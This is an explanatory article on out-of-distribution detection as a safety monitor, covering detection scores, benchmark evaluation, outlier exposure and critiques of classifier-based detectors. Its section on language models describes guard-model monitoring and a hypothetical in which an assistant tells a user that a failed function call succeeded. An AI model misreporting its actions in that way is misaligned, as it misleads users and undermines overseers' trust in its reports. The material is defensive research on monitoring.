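# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety monitor for general and non-image models

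## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why use it as a safety monitor?

Out-of-distribution detection methods identify inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was built to handle. A detector gives each input a score, and when the score is high enough, the system declines to answer, hands control to a person, or sends the input for review. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn its driver and hand over control when the road contains something absent from its training. The paper also describes a food classifier that should reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish.

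Researchers developed most of the methods and vocabulary while working on image classifiers. They now apply the methods to language models too, hoping that unfamiliarity can serve as an early sign of unsafe behaviour.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A data distribution is a source of examples, described by how probable each example is. For a classifier, each example pairs an input $X$, such as an image, with a label $Y$, the name of what it shows, and the distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives every pair a probability. The *reference distribution* is the source that a detector treats as normal, usually the source of the training data. An input from that source is *in-distribution* (ID), and an input from a different source is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

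These definitions concern sources, and a single input can be likely under two sources at once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, that even the founding papers never defined "out-of-distribution" mathematically, and they propose a strict definition. A source counts as OOD if some region of possible examples holds nearly all of that source's probability and almost none of the reference distribution's. Photographs of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of labelled animals, because the animal dataset gives zero probability to a car with the label "car". A source that overlaps heavily with the reference distribution would not qualify, however different the two are on average.

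An unusual input can come from the same source as the training data and just be rare there. *Anomaly detection* looks for inputs that differ strongly from other data points, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes it from OOD detection for this reason. Writers on AI safety often use the two terms interchangeably.

A change in the source of the inputs can be semantic or covariate. In a *semantic shift*, the subject changes, such as when an input belongs to a class that never appeared in training. In a *covariate shift*, the appearance changes but the right answer stays the same, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that was not trained to recognise bicycles. Night-time is a covariate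 shift, because the objects are familiar but look different, and the system may recognise them less well.

Detection research conventionally targets only semantic shift. Inputs with covariate shift count as in-distribution (ID) because a good classifier should cope with them. This convention suits benchmarks better than safety monitors, since a car that misjudges distances in the dark is dangerous even if it meets no new kind of object. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a designer may want the model to decide only on inputs exactly like its training data, so that any shift is a reason to stop. More generally, they hold that the application should determine which distribution matters. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs count as ID before a detector can test for them.

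Benchmarks also grade unfamiliar data by difficulty. *Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the reference data, while *far-OOD* inputs plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) uses slightly different definitions, in which near-OOD data have only semantic shift and far-OOD data also have a marked covariate shift. Neither rule works well when the reference data are broad. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near-OOD from far-OOD by meaning alone for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, so they sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors did on them.

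### From a score to an alarm

An *OOD score* $S(x)$ gives each input $x$ a number that is higher when the input looks less familiar. The detector flags the input if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold the operator picks.

Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs the scores 0.5 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.4, it flags both OOD inputs and, wrongly, the ID input at 0.6. *Recall* is the share of inputs deserving a flag that get one, here 2 out of 2. The *false positive rate* is the share of familiar or harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 1 out of 3. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses the OOD input at 0.5, so recall falls to 1 out of 2.

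Each threshold gives a different tradeoff between recall and false positives, so researchers usually summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note a more convenient interpretation of the AUROC as the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The five scores above make six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input scores higher in every pair except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

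Another common measure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. (The "false positives" are OOD inputs accepted as ID, the opposite mistake from a false alarm.) With only three ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all three. The threshold must then be above 0.6, so the detector also accepts the OOD input at 0.5. That is one of the two OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 50%. The same five scores give an AUROC of 0.83, so a detector can have a respectable-sounding AUROC and still miss half of the OOD inputs at this threshold.

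Papers differ on whether FPR@95 measures errors on ID or OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which would be one third in the example. Below, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted.

### Two basic scores

Research on OOD detection started from a very simple score, the *maximum softmax probability*. A neural classifier computes a raw number $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

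$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and a low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input. As an OOD score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94, so the score is 0.06. Logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give a top probability of 0.51 and a score of 0.49.

Classifiers are overconfident. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. This is partly because the exponential in the softmax formula turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Confidence can still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs if it tends to be lower on them than on familiar ones. In this experiment, it tended to be lower on noise than on real digits, and the AUROC for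 telling the two apart was 90%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the same score on text, so text has been part of this research from the beginning. With a classifier trained on film reviews, the score separated those reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. It did worse with a program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech: 80% for tweets, and only 61% for blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. Text that was only slightly unfamiliar was already difficult to detect in these early tests.

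The *Mahalanobis distance* ignores the classifier's final probabilities and uses its internal activations. Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers, or feature vector, that a network computes for input $x$ in its next-to-last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training data through the network and compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

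$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

(Lee and colleagues negate this score and call it a confidence.) The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by the spread of the data in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the mean along the first feature gets a score of $5^2/1^2 = 25$. An input 5 units away along the second gets $5^2/10^2 = 0.25$, because familiar data often lie that far from the mean. The Euclidean distance is the same for both inputs. If a model has no classes, the mean of all the reference data can replace the class means.

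The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. It can flag an input that lies far from every cloud even when the input falls deep inside one class's region, where the softmax probability is high. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the softmax score caught 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score caught 55%. Two refinements, a small adjustment to each input and a weighted sum of scores from several layers, raised the figure to 96%, which is an FPR@95 of about 4%. Nearly two thirds of the gain over softmax therefore came from the refinements, and Zhang and colleagues list this paper among early works that tuned their settings on test data, which tends to make results look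 better than they should. *MahaVar* (2026) still builds on the basic idea, using a version that first scales all feature vectors to the same length.

Another natural score for language models is perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) low probabilities on average.

### Why unfamiliarity should trigger caution

The safety argument starts from the fact that good behaviour in training and testing is weaker evidence of how a system will behave under other conditions. The further those conditions depart from the tests, the weaker the evidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that classifiers often fail without warning, so a diagnostic model may return a confident answer on a case that a doctor should have seen.

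Developers can train a classifier to recognise known failures, but they have no examples of failures that nobody has imagined. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes modelling all possible unknown distributions as intractable. An OOD detector can avoid this problem, at least in principle, because it can work from familiar data alone. If a system is least trustworthy where conditions differ from training, and a score can measure that difference, then a high score is a reason for caution even when no one can say what might go wrong.

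Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, make this case for language models. Companies often pair a language model with a *guard model*, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Suppose every function call (an instruction from the assistant to outside software) in the guard model's training data succeeds, and all those conversations are labelled "safe". After release, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that conversations with function calls are safe, so it labels this one safe too. An OOD detector can flag the conversation without any concept of lying, because the error makes it unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues therefore propose raising an alarm if either monitor flags a conversation.

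OOD monitors raise false alarms because most strange inputs are harmless. To measure these false alarms, Feng and colleagues include a test set of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They argue that developers can add harmless oddities to the training data so that they are no longer OOD, and that some false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure. Adding training data seems better suited to oddities that recur than to the many that occur only once.

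How much false alarms matter depends on how rare real failures are, which the AUROC does not reflect. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a detector has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 50 harmful conversations and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, or 200 false alarms for each success. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the conversation to a slower, more careful automatic check, but probably not if a person has to read each one.

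The case for out-of-distribution detection as a safety monitor entered the AI safety agenda largely through *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems for the machine-learning community by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). They place anomaly detection under monitoring, one of four areas of work, and take as their model the organisations that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers with few catastrophes. Such organisations need detectors that warn operators of hazards with high recall and few false alarms, because people who hear too many alarms stop responding. They also argue that novelty is itself a sign of misuse, because familiar tricks are easier to block and people who want to misuse a model therefore have an incentive to try new ones. When a detector flags something novel, it can switch the system to a fail-safe policy and alert a person. Hendrycks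 and colleagues noted, however, that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise at the time.

The Pragmatic AI Safety series (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, presented the same aim to readers concerned with existential risk. Besides malicious users, its much longer list of targets includes deceptive systems, hidden "Trojan" behaviour planted in a model, and systems that exploit flaws in their own objectives. The series also suggests building cautious agents, with detectors that block any unprecedented action. One criticism it records is that an alarm about a rogue system may come too late for anyone to stop it. This is a serious objection to a detector that watches for damage in the world, but less so to one that examines a request or planned action before anything has happened, as most OOD detectors would. The series also notes that anomaly detection for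 text had received less attention than the rest of the field.

### The doubt about general models

Dan Hendrycks also taught this material in the ML Safety Course of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* presented a trial version in August 2022. The lectures on anomaly detection used image benchmarks like those described above, which treat one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar. They also covered outlier exposure, which trains a detector on an extra dataset that represents unfamiliar inputs, and tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

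In late September 2022, an engineer from the oil and gas industry with no working experience in machine learning published a review of the course while taking part in Refine, an incubator for alignment research (Conjecture, *What I Learned Running Refine*, 2022). The engineer welcomed monitoring as a crucial part of any safety system but had two doubts about how these techniques would scale. First, declaring one dataset ID and another OOD seems useful when the designer already knows which kinds of data belong on which side, but the engineer was unsure that the line between them would stay clear with more general and more powerful systems. Second, the engineer asked what a detector that works by having a model predict transformations of images could offer a model that does not classify images.

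Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, replied to the point about datasets in a comment that the reviewer included. He wrote that a detector that uses a particular dataset as its OOD examples can also detect OOD inputs unlike anything in that dataset. If he is right, which experiments can test, designers need only a sample of unfamiliar inputs and don't have to foresee every kind.

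The reply does not settle what counts as familiar. Unlike a ten-class image classifier, a model trained on much of the internet has no list of what it should handle. Its training data contain at least a little of almost everything, so under the strict definition of Zhang and colleagues it is hard to name a kind of ordinary text that would count as OOD. The comment did not address the question about image transformations.

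## Does a detector built with one pair of datasets catch other unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers usually test an OOD detector with a pair of datasets. They train a classifier on one, treat the other as OOD, score held-out images from both, and report the AUROC. Most papers repeat this for several OOD datasets and average the results. Zhang and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets. CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution set of 200 ImageNet classes, are near-OOD. The other four are far-OOD.

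The averages can hide large differences between datasets. *RankOOD* (2025), which proposes a new detection method, also reports results for many older ones on each dataset, with CIFAR-100 as the reference distribution. One older method, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of the network, has an AUROC of 98% for handwritten digits, 54% for house numbers and 42% for scenery, which it tends to rate as more familiar than CIFAR-100 itself. Testing this detector only on digits would have made it look nearly perfect.

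### How results depend on the pair

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found no method that performed best on all 16 pairs they made from three familiar datasets and seven unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis score beat the softmax score on 14 pairs, but on only 7 when they cut the training data to a tenth. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples.

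They also built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that the problem does not come from implementation details. In the first, the OOD points lie far from every familiar point and from the boundary between the two classes. The classifier is therefore very confident about them, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray familiar points, and the softmax score reaches 100% while the distance reaches only 32.5%.

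The size of the reference dataset also matters. The table below gives AUROCs for the softmax score, the Mahalanobis score, the nearest-neighbour score and activation shaping (ASH). The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training examples in feature space. ASH removes part of the network's activations before computing a confidence score. The first four columns come from Zhang and colleagues. The last comes from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), where the figures are averages over 13 networks.

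| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | ImageNet, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% | 59.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 79.5% |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on the two standard ImageNet tests. On ImageNet-OOD, the simple softmax score from 2016 does slightly better than ASH.

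Part of the explanation is that two datasets usually differ in more than their subjects. Different people collected the images from different websites and cropped them differently. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to remove such differences with ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are missing from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes but belong to the same parent collection. On an older test set from another source, three newer methods beat the softmax score by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the first method led by 0.7 points and the other two had no lead.

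Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors react more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. For example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident of the right answer. But two of the newer detectors, which had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 61%. Detectors also flagged blurred photographs at better than chance when run on untrained networks with random weights, for which no data are familiar. A good AUROC on a pair of datasets may therefore partly measure how differently the two sets of photographs look.

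Some test sets also contain images wrongly labeled as OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. In the scenery dataset Places, 59.5% of the images showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes, as did 25.6% in Textures. These errors penalize better classifiers. If a strong network recognizes the oranges behind a flying fox, its high confidence is correct because orange is a known class, but the benchmark counts the image as a missed OOD input.

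Bitterwolf and colleagues then assembled a clean test set, NINCO, checking each of its 5,879 images by hand, and reported results separately for its 64 classes. Their best detector used the Mahalanobis distance on a large pretrained network. It still accepted 98% of images of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, usually classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of images of doughnuts, classifying them as bagels. With a different network, the same method did well on NINCO overall but accepted every plain black image. A failed camera could produce such an image, and most people would expect any detector to catch it.

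The most basic mistake is to treat a class as OOD when the classifier was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found this mistake in a test with scanned documents, where memos were the supposedly unfamiliar class. The detector's AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model. The mistake is probably rare in the standard benchmarks. Balachandran's check for it flagged only one of 24 common dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair even without the mistake.

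### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

All the detectors so far work from familiar data alone. Woodside's reply to the course reviewer concerned detectors that also train on OOD examples, and the standard way to build one is outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They take a finished classifier and train it a little longer on two datasets at once. On familiar images, the classifier still has to predict the right label. On images from the extra dataset, called outliers, it has to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. With $k$ classes, training minimises

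$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p(c\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. The second is smallest when every class gets probability $1/k$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. If the input in the earlier three-class softmax example is an outlier, the second term is 2.40 for the confident prediction (top probability 0.94) and 1.18 for the less confident one (top probability 0.51), close to the minimum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. After training, the OOD score is still the softmax score.

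For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small pictures from the web. The researchers removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR and did not tune the method to the test datasets. Over eight OOD datasets, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The method also improved detection for a film review classifier. With Wikipedia sentences as the outliers, its average AUROC over ten other text collections rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

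These averages again cover very different cases. The next table gives some of the individual AUROCs from the same paper.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test data | Softmax score | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | 80.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random black-and-white-style noise | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
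| Places365 (365 kinds of place) | 69 other kinds of place | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence for Woodside's claim. Noise looks nothing like a photograph from the web, so the classifier must have learned something more general than how to recognise its outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found similar evidence when they exposed a house-number classifier to natural photographs and tested it on icons and emojis. At the threshold that catches 95% of the icons and emojis, exposure cut false alarms from 11.4% to 0.3%. But outlier exposure added almost nothing in the last two rows, where the unfamiliar images are much like the familiar ones.

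The outliers have to be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detection when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 30 outlier classes from CIFAR-100 worked better than ten, but going beyond 30 made little difference. The number of images matters less, since 50,000 did nearly as well as the whole web collection. Familiar images with added noise were poor outliers, because the classifier learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Similarly, with text, the researchers had to edit the outlier sentences to look more like the familiar data, because otherwise the classifier could pick them out by superficial cues.

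Later tests were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version of their benchmark, some of the classes used as outliers also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. With the classes kept apart, outlier exposure still raised near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 94.8%. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, near-OOD AUROC rose only from 83.3% to 84.8%, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on the full 1,000 classes, partly because it is hard to find outliers that do not overlap with the test data. Finding outliers gets harder as the familiar data becomes broader, because less data remains that counts as unfamiliar.

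Recent papers disagree about how serious this problem is. *GAFD-CC* (2025) holds that the method is limited by how representative its outliers are, and *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions of a near-OOD task. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method paints artificial objects into street scenes from a list of 90 kinds, 20 of which occur in the test sets. Performance fell when the list was shortened, which the study attributes to reduced variety rather than to the missing test objects. A quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit, with no measurable loss on known objects.

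Woodside's claim therefore holds as long as the outliers are varied and the new inputs are not too similar to the familiar data. The second condition is more worrying for a safety monitor, since a dangerous input may look very much like a harmless one.

### What a classifier's scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, offers an explanation for these uneven results. They presented the argument at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025 under a narrower title, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. Most detectors rely on a classifier trained only to tell the known classes apart. A feature-based score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from familiar ones, and a confidence score measures how sure the classifier is about which known label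 to choose. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different source.

The difference matters because a classifier only needs to learn what its task requires. To separate cars from trucks, it does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If dogs share the features it uses to recognise trucks, it may confidently label a dog as a truck. This happened when Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network was about as confident on dogs as on real trucks, so no score based on its confidence could have separated them.

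They ran a similar test with features. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly classified 95% of test images from those classes. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The images contained enough information to tell the two animals apart, but the network had not learned to extract it.

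To estimate how much information is missing from larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ImageNet images from OOD images using the networks' features. The oracle is trained with labels showing which images are OOD, which no real detector would have. They argue that if the oracle cannot separate held-out images, no other method using the same features can. They call the difference between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect AUROC the irreducible error.

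This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar inputs formed a tight cluster and OOD inputs formed a ring around it, the oracle would fail while a simple distance score would succeed. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector. The error is also irreducible only for a given network, since another network might extract better features from the same images.

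Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, and many of their errors came from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including directions in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not differ. Li and colleagues reduced the features to whatever number of directions worked best for a particular OOD dataset, which raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. The choice did not carry over to other datasets. For one network, keeping 32 directions helped detect ImageNet-OOD but made the detector worse at catching textures and the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist. A designer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be cannot know which directions to keep.

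Confidence scores fail in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so classifiers rightly give any one label low confidence. Confidence scores separated these ambiguous but familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also confident about many unfamiliar images. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the OOD images as familiar.

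Some of those acceptances may have been correct. One of the paper's main examples is the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, where confidence scores did no better than guessing. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that these images often show zebras, which are a known ImageNet class. Such overlaps cannot explain the overall result, because on ImageNet-OOD, which people had checked for them, the softmax score's FPR@95 was 83% for a small network and still 56% for the largest one.

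Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar test data. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the four confidence scores had FPR@95s of 95% to 96%, about what random scores would give. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the scores also accepted most of the unfamiliar text, though the paper's text gives FPR@95s above 92% and its table lists 83% to 88%.

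The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. Under the usual convention, that makes it a covariate shift, and a model that classifies its inputs correctly should be confident about them. QNLI is a fairer test because its task and labels are different.

Balachandran responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. In 19 tests free of the labelling mistake, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector that used only familiar data matched it. In one test, on posts from internet discussion groups, the unfamiliar class was the group on Macintosh hardware. The detectors scored between 51% and 60%, and the classifier scored 88%. So the gap between detectors and classifier also appears in text and scanned documents, including cases where the information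 needed for detection is clearly present.

The argument shows that these scores are indirect, but an indirect measure can still be useful, as a smoke alarm is for detecting fire. A score's usefulness depends on whether its link to the source of the input holds for the inputs a system will actually meet. The experiments suggest that this link is strong for some unfamiliar inputs and almost absent for others, and that a designer cannot tell which inputs are which from the familiar data.

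### Attempts at a repair

A classifier has only known labels to choose from, so an obvious remedy is to add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

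This was a harsh test, because two classes are a very small sample of all unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried an extra class with much more varied outliers and found that it helped, though less than outlier exposure with the ordinary classes. The hamsters still illustrate, as CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 did, that unfamiliar inputs are hardest to catch when they resemble a known class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant disease, says the extra class depends on the strong and demanding assumption that someone already has labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs.

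Li and colleagues accept that outlier exposure improves detection on most datasets with new classes. In their test with CIFAR-10, it did not help detect handwritten digits, and they attribute this to how little digits resemble natural photographs. Their main objection is that the training teaches a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of images, including some it ought to handle. On altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar CIFAR-10 classes, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen their settings so that accuracy barely changed, but they measured it on ordinary test images, which would not reveal this damage.

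A developer building a safety monitor could avoid some of this drawback by applying outlier exposure to a copy of the model. The copy would only raise alarms, and the original would still perform the task. This requires running two models, and the copy might still raise false alarms on blurred or unusual pictures that the original handles well.

Another popular remedy is to measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, for instance by training several copies and checking whether their predictions differ. The differences tend to be larger far from the training data. But they also shrink as the training data grow, and would disappear with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When Li and colleagues added familiar training data for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a score based on this kind of uncertainty became worse at detecting OOD inputs.

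Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together worked better than using either alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores fail when a network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. Li and colleagues also reject generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, as a general solution.

### Does broader training help?

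Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A network trained to distinguish thousands of kinds of objects keeps more of the features that might reveal a new kind. Across 54 image models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to be better at detecting OOD images.

The problem persisted even in the largest model tested, which belongs to DINOv2, a family of networks trained without labels on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still had an irreducible error of more than 5%, and the best practical detector did clearly worse. A theoretical loss of 5% is not large for a monitor, and the gap between the information in the features and what a detector can use without OOD examples is a larger concern.

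The kind of pretraining also matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks first trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, made much better detectors than networks trained only on the usual 1,000-class subset. Some networks pretrained on web images and their captions were among the most accurate classifiers in the study but surprisingly poor detectors.

The reason pretraining helps is less clear. Li and colleagues saw a sharp jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD for models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Those models had already learned about the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar, so the test no longer measured how they respond to something new. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar effect on NINCO, but found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no special advantage on the test classes that ImageNet-21K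 contains.

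## How does predicting image transformations reveal unfamiliar images?

Li and colleagues trace many missed detections to distinctions that a classifier never had to learn. One remedy is to train the network on an extra task that makes it learn more about the familiar images. This can be a *pretext task*, which is a training task whose labels come from the data itself. One example, from the ML Safety Course, is predicting how far an image has been rotated.

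### Learning from a single class

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, studied the case where the designer has pictures of one familiar class, such as dogs, and no examples of anything else. Training an ordinary classifier on these pictures is useless, because it can always answer "dog" and be right. Golan and El-Yaniv instead flipped, shifted and rotated each picture in 72 different combinations and trained a network to identify which combination had been applied.

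With rotations alone, the method works like this:

1. Rotate each familiar training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and label each copy with its angle.
2. Train a network to name the angle.
3. Rotate a new image in the same four ways, and record the probability that the network gives to the correct angle each time.
4. Give the image a high OOD score if those probabilities are low.

The program that scores the image also rotates it, so the correct angles are always available. A network trained on dogs can learn that heads are usually above paws and use their positions to predict the angle. A photograph of a bicycle has neither a head nor paws, so the network's predictions tend to be worse.

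If $R_r(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by the angle $r$, the score is the average loss over the four angles:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p(r \mid R_r(x))$$

A network that gives each correct angle a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.05. If it can only guess, it gives each angle a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. The loss can be even higher when the network is confidently wrong, reaching 4.61 if it gives each correct angle a probability of 0.01.

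For each of the 72 transformations, Golan and El-Yaniv fit a probability distribution to the network's outputs on familiar images. Their score treats a new image as familiar if the network's outputs for it are probable under those distributions. Mistakes that the network usually makes on familiar images therefore don't by themselves make a new image count as unfamiliar. A simpler score, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct transformation, did only slightly worse.

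On CIFAR-10, Golan and El-Yaniv treated each of the ten classes in turn as familiar and the other nine as OOD. Their method's average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method. With aeroplanes as the familiar class, it scored 74.7%, slightly below an older method's 74.9%, although they had given the older method an advantage by choosing its settings with hindsight. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, their method reached 88.8%, while the earlier methods did little better than guessing.

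They also checked what a network had learned from handwritten threes. They started with a picture of a zero and gradually changed its pixels to raise its familiarity score. After 200 steps, the zero resembled a three. Pictures of threes hardly changed under the same process, which suggests that the network had learned something about the shape of a three and not just how to spot rotations.

This work partly answers the course reviewer's question about models that do not classify images. The detector is a separate network that needs no class labels, so it could screen the camera images reaching a robot even if the robot's main model did not classify anything. It still needs images, and it has to process each one many times (72 in the full version).

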